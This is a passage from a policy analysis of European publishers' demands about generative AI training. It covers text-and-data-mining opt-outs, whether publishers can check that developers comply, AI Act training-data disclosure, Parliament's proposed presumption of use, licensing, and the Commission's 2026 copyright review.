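Developers and open-knowledge groups reply that a crawler cannot obey instructions that contradict each other or lack a settled meaning. The Disruptive Competition Project gives the example of a site that reserves its rights through TDMRep but allows GPTBot in its robots.txt file. The publisher may have meant to let the crawler visit the site but not mine it, but OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather training data, so permission to visit looks like permission to train. The Project concludes that only robots.txt is mature enough for opt-outs and that the Internet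 Engineering Task Force (IETF), an international standards body, should extend it.

Paul Keller, an editor of the IETF's draft vocabulary for AI preferences, wrote in Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* in December 2025 that the work had largely stalled since the summer. The draft defined only "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and neither definition was close to consensus. Meanwhile, the internet company Cloudflare had introduced its own three categories, for training, search and supplying material for AI answers. A group of mainly American online publishers and network companies had released Really Simple Licensing, a protocol with six categories.

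The same signal also has different legal effects in different countries, according to Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026). A reservation that removes the Article 4 exception in the EU may have no effect elsewhere. LAION also argued in its appeal that software must be able to find a restriction, understand it and classify it without risk of misinterpretation.

These are good arguments for a common vocabulary, particularly for a publisher that wants to permit some uses and forbid others. They are less convincing as reasons to ignore `tdm-reservation: 1`, which has only one meaning under Article 4. A developer able to process billions of pages can surely check for seven formats and leave out a page if two conflict. The licensing terms in TDMRep's policy files are harder to process automatically, as the Disruptive Competition Project argues, but a developer can respect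 the reservation without interpreting them.

### Can publishers tell whether developers obeyed?

FEP complains that rightholders cannot check whether developers obey an opt-out. Kneschke could find his own pictures only because LAION had published its dataset, whereas commercial developers generally keep theirs secret. The training summaries that the AI Act requires do not list individual books.

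Server logs help a little. If a publisher blocks GPTBot in robots.txt and its log shows GPTBot still fetching pages, it has evidence that the block was ignored, provided the visitor was OpenAI's crawler and not another program using its name. Logs are much less useful for TDMRep, because the crawler may have to fetch a page to receive the reservation. A developer that then deletes the page leaves the same trace as one that trains on it. If a novel is sold through a shop, the shop holds the log, not the publisher.

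Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes a widely used set of open licences, agrees with rightholders that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, but gives no figures. Even a reliable count of ignored robots.txt files would mostly cover websites, and would not show how often developers train on e-books whose publishers had opted out. On this point FEP's complaint seems justified.

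Pirated copies make checking harder still. Whoever pirates an e-book may remove its metadata along with the copy protection, so a developer could respect every reservation its software detects and still train on books whose publishers had opted out. Article 4 does not cover pirated copies, because it requires lawful access. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports on a 2026 case that GEMA brought against Suno, a music generator. The Munich Regional Court found that Suno had no lawful access to songs it had taken from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions.

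Copies made before an opt-out cause a similar problem. LAION's dataset contains links, so a developer that uses it must download each picture itself and can check for a reservation then. A dataset of books usually contains the text itself. If a developer copied a novel in 2021 and its publisher adopted TDMRep in 2024, the old file would not reflect the change, and the developer would have to look up the publisher's current position before each new training run. A publisher that got a chatbot to recite a page of the novel would have good evidence that the developer had used the book, but could not tell whether the developer had copied it before or after the opt-out.

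## What does FEP want changed?

FEP wants the European Commission and the member states to enforce existing law and to add rules that would help publishers prove infringement. Some of these rules would need new legislation, but in its main statements on AI, FEP does not ask the EU to reopen the 2019 directive.

### From the AI Act to March 2026

FEP was fairly optimistic when COREPER, the committee of member states' ambassadors in Brussels, approved the AI Act in early 2024. In its *FEP Statement on the COREPER adoption of the AI Act*, it called transparency about training data "essential" for enforcing publishers' rights and expected it to help a licensing market develop. FEP was already more cautious when Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024. It wrote in *Europe becomes a model for the rest of the world* (2024) that AI companies must not be left to write the official guidance alone,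 and that the information they publish "must really help rightsholders".

The Act left the details of disclosure to the Commission, where the debate continued. On 29 October 2024, FEP and 23 other organisations wrote to the EU institutions and member states asking for a "meaningful implementation" of the Act, according to FEP's *Cultural Creators Industries call on meaningful implementation of the AI Act*. In February 2025, FEP and 37 other organisations signed a charter on AI and copyright, as Publishers Weekly reported. A month later, FEP was among a group of rightholders who told the drafters of the Act's code of practice that "no code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft", according to Fortune (2025).

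The Commission published the final code and a disclosure template in July 2025. The European Publishers Council (EPC), a group of media companies, announced in *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) that it had joined other rightholders in rejecting both. They said the template would not give "sufficient" transparency about most of the works used. FEP may well have agreed, but the announcement does not name the other signatories, so it is not good evidence of FEP's position.

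FEP's most detailed demands are in its press release of 10 March 2026. That day, the European Parliament adopted *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution that does not bind the Commission, by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. FEP endorsed Parliament's call for more transparency and described favourably Parliament's proposals on licensing and a presumption of use. It added that statutory damages and new duties for online platforms "might need to be explored". FEP's president, Sonia Draga, asked the Commission and member states to "actually enforce the law" and to give publishers tools to enforce their rights.

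### Which books did a developer use?

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, its formal reply to the resolution, explains what the template requires. Developers must describe the public and private datasets they used and list all the large public ones. For material from the web, they must name their crawlers, give the collection period, describe the type of content and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

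The list of domains is much more useful to a newspaper than to a book publisher, which may find a bookshop's domain on the list but not the titles the developer copied from it. If the summary names a public dataset of books, the publisher may be able to look up its titles there, but a general description of a private dataset is unlikely to help. The Commission also recommends that developers answer rightholders' questions about works on particular domains, but this is voluntary.

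The AI Office checks whether the summaries follow the template, and since August 2026 it has had the power to take enforcement action against developers that publish incomplete ones. But even a complete summary may not tell a publisher whether a developer used a particular novel, so better enforcement would only partly address FEP's complaint.

Parliament wants developers to provide an itemised list of every protected work they used. It suggests that they send the list to the EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, which would act as a trusted intermediary and notify the rightholders. A publisher could then demand payment or sue. Parliament considers that the identity of the works alone is not a trade secret, though it also asks the Commission to protect confidential business information.

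The technology industry objects that such duties amount to a "compliance tax". This concern is reasonable for web pages, because a dataset can contain billions of them, many without reliable information about who owns them. Books are easier to list, because European publishers have only millions of titles in stock, and a developer that holds complete e-books can usually identify them by title or ISBN. A chapter that a crawler found on an unrelated website would be harder to identify. A duty to list only the complete books in a dataset would cost far less than Parliament's version and would give FEP's members most of what they need.

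### A presumption of use in court

Parliament also wants courts to presume that a developer used a work if the developer has not met its disclosure duties. FEP describes this as one of several measures to "support enforcement".

Suppose a publisher opted a novel out of text and data mining in 2024 and suspects that a developer used it to train a model in 2026. The model can summarise the plot but does not reproduce any passage. Today, the publisher would normally have to prove that the developer copied the book. The plot summary is weak evidence, because the model could have learned the plot from reviews. Only the developer has the training files, so the publisher could easily lose even if its suspicion is correct.

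With the presumption, the publisher would instead have to show that it holds the rights, that the model is on the EU market and that the developer's disclosure is incomplete. The court would then assume that the developer had used the novel. The developer could rebut this by searching its files and showing that the novel is not among them. If it had deleted the files or refused to search them, it would probably lose on this point. Parliament also wants the developer to pay the publisher's reasonable legal costs if the publisher wins the case.

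But the developer could still have a defence under Article 4, which in Advocate General Szpunar's view permits training, if it showed that it copied the novel lawfully in 2023, before the publisher opted out. The publisher would then have to argue that training in 2026 involved new copies. The developer might also argue that it did all the copying in the United States. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, reports that the German justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, has raised this problem, pointing out that the Munich Regional Court applied US law to training in the United States in *GEMA v Suno*. The presumption would therefore help less against American developers, unless the EU also adopted Parliament's proposal to apply EU copyright law to every model on the EU market, wherever its training took place.

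The European Parliament's resolution leaves unclear how far the presumption would go. One passage provides only for a presumption that the developer *used* the work, while another adds that this would trigger the legal consequences of *infringement*. If courts followed the second passage literally, a developer that had respected every opt-out might lose because its records were incomplete. The narrower version seems easier to defend because only the developer knows what is in its files, while a publisher can prove its own rights and opt-out.

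It is also unclear how serious a failure to disclose would have to be to trigger the presumption. Parliament would apply it where a developer has not "fully complied", so leaving out one small dataset might expose the developer to claims over any book in Europe. Rebutting them all, even if possible, would be expensive, particularly for a small company. But a developer could avoid the presumption by disclosing what it used, so if the rule worked well, publishers might seldom need to invoke it.

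### Licences and the right to refuse

FEP sees "room for an AI licensing market" and supports voluntary licences. It welcomed Parliament's view that publishers may refuse to license their works and that there can be no mandatory or uniform scheme. Under a mandatory licence, a developer could use any book by paying the publisher a set fee, and the publisher could not refuse or ask for more. Under a voluntary system, a poetry publisher could refuse while an academic publisher sold a one-year licence for its journals.

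Parliament also favours voluntary collective licensing for each sector, which would spare a developer from negotiating separately with hundreds of small publishers. It wants individual authors and small companies to be able to join such schemes. It opposes a single global licence for a flat payment, but it has asked the Commission to look for a way to pay rightholders for past uses.

Some licensing of books already takes place. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that major publishers were pursuing agreements with AI companies while trying to prevent unauthorised use of their books. Participants discussed these deals in September 2025 at a digital rights meeting of the Frankfurt Book Fair, with speakers from HarperCollins and the German book trade association. This suggests a market for large publishers but offers little evidence about small ones. FEP's March 2026 release gives neither prices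 nor the number of deals, so it is hard to judge how much income its members lose when developers train on their books without paying.

Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*, a blog post from May 2026, argues that individual licences for training are unworkable because nobody can calculate what one book contributes to a model trained on billions of works, which leaves no basis for a price. According to the post, most known deals instead cover content that an AI system retrieves while answering a question, where each use is easier to trace. It concludes that payment for training would need a collective scheme or a compulsory levy on AI companies.

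The point about price is less persuasive than it looks. A library can bargain over the price of a package of e-books without calculating what each one contributes to its readers' education. Publishers' weak bargaining power is a bigger problem. A developer that can do without one publisher's novels will not pay much for them, and a developer that can copy them undetected has little reason to pay at all. This is why FEP calls transparency "a precondition for any licensing or enforcement".

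A levy would conflict with FEP's position if paying it let developers use every book, because that would amount to the mandatory licence that FEP rejects. It would not have to conflict if publishers could still refuse the use of their books, since it would then only provide some income for publishers who did not refuse.

### Damages and online platforms

Statutory damages are sums fixed by law that a court can award without proof of actual loss. They would help a publisher that can prove a developer copied its books but cannot show how many sales it lost. If the law set €1,000 per title, for instance, a publisher with 500 infringed titles could claim €500,000. FEP has not proposed an amount, and it would limit the measure to "mass copyright infringers".

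European courts usually base damages on the rightholder's loss, the infringer's profit or what a licence would have cost. If a licence for one novel is cheap, a developer might save money by copying first and paying only if a publisher catches it. A fixed sum above the normal licence fee would remove that advantage. But a developer that used a dataset of a million books could then owe an enormous amount, and the EU would have to decide whether a developer that made an honest mistake about an opt-out should pay as much as one that used a pirate library.

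FEP gives even less detail about platforms. It mentions duties for those that "facilitate the training of AI or the sale of AI-generated output". The first part could mean that a website hosting datasets must remove pirated books, and the second that an online bookshop must label books written by AI. The AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, but that duty does not apply to the bookshop.

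FEP says AI-generated "fake books" have "overtaken the market" on online bookselling sites. It gives no figures, and publishers' turnover fell only slightly in 2025, so the claim needs better evidence. Such books could still crowd a site's search results without taking much revenue, which would be a good enough reason to label them.

### The Frankfurt Appeal

On 6 October 2026, publishers at the Frankfurt Book Fair made similar demands in the Frankfurt Appeal. More than 150 book publishers called on the EU to make developers disclose the works they train on, according to The Village Україна's *Понад 150 видавців вимагають від ЄС зобов'язати розробників ШІ розкривати дані* (2026). They argued that developers have the technical means to disclose this and often ignore opt-outs. Without the information, publishers cannot prove infringement, and most could not afford a long lawsuit against a large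 company anyway.

The *Frankfurter Appell* of the Börsenverein, the German Publishers and Booksellers Association, calls in its subtitle for data transparency and effective means of enforcement, which are also FEP's two main demands. The appeal appears on the Börsenverein's website, and FEP lists the association as a member. Press reports describe the signatories as publishers and do not mention FEP, so they give no evidence that the appeal is an official FEP text.

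The signatories differ from FEP mainly in their order of priorities. According to Dupuy, they want policymakers to make existing rules effective before adding new ones. FEP asked for enforcement and new tools together. But the AI Act requires only a summary of the training data, which is hard to read as a list of every book. The Commission could improve the summaries without a new law by revising its template, for example to ask for more detail about collections of books.

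Elizabeth Crossick, who leads AI policy at the information and publishing group RELX, cited the appeal at the fair but put more weight on new rules. She argued that litigation comes too late because developers have already taken the content by then. She called for stricter rules in advance and provisions on liability.

### The Commission's copyright review

The Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive and planning a separate legislative initiative on copyright. In May 2026 it published a call for evidence on both, which closed on 25 June. According to the Wolters Kluwer post, the Commission did not expect to reopen the text of the directive at that stage. Its ideas for the new initiative included better access to information about how works are used, and mediation or arbitration to help the parties agree on licences.

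This approach suits FEP quite well. If the EU reopened the directive, publishers could ask for a narrower Article 4, but other groups would ask for broader exceptions. Creative Commons, for example, told the Commission in October 2026 that uncertainty about the mining exceptions harms public-interest research. It wants a broader Article 3 and a right for researchers to share the datasets they mined, so others can reproduce their results. It also proposes a levy that would fund openly available information but would not give rightholders a right to payment.

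Parliament's resolution also urges the Commission not to restrict research. But its presumption of use would cover any generative model on the EU market, which could include one released by a university. A university that copied every book lawfully under Article 3 might still have to defend itself because its list was incomplete. An exemption for non-commercial research models would address this with little harm to publishers, as long as companies could not use such models to avoid disclosure.

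There is more agreement on a public register of opt-outs. Parliament suggests that EUIPO run one, without invalidating opt-outs that publishers have already made, and Creative Commons also supports an EU register. In its reply to Parliament, the European Commission wrote that it was finishing a study of a register based on digital fingerprints. Software would calculate a fingerprint from a novel's text, for example, and could then recognise the text even if somebody had removed the metadata. The Commission wants to ensure that such a register respects the Berne Convention, the international copyright treaty under which countries may not make protection depend on registration.

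The Commission also promised to explore ways to help rightholders obtain information, conclude licences and enforce their rights, but it did not commit to a presumption of use. A further consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November 2026 and covered AI, live-event piracy, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

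The day after the consultation closed, the European Commission promised to "support creators" and "safeguard human creativity" in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026). Cornelißen reports that the programme schedules a legislative package affecting copyright for the second quarter of 2027. On 20 November, Germany and 14 other member states urged the Commission to make a proposal soon. According to Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026), they want fair payment for rightholders, and the German culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, also called for more transparency about training data and better enforcement.

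A week later, the German news agency dpa reported on the German government's response to the consultation. Germany proposes that AI companies pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human works, even if no particular work is recognisable in it. The payment would not depend on where the systems were trained. Collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to rightholders who allow free training on their works. Those who opt out would negotiate their own licences. Companies would also have to show that they comply with EU copyright law. The government warned that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less available.

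The German plan would preserve the right to refuse, which FEP cares about. It also goes further than FEP's March demands, which did not include a general payment on AI output. Collecting societies had asked for something like it. GEMA told a committee of the German parliament in February 2026 that any payment model must include output, and Cornelißen notes that the societies would benefit from administering the money. A book's author and publisher might disagree about whether to opt out. A novelist who expects little from a licence negotiated by the publisher may prefer a payment through a collecting society, while the publisher may prefer to opt out and look for a better deal.
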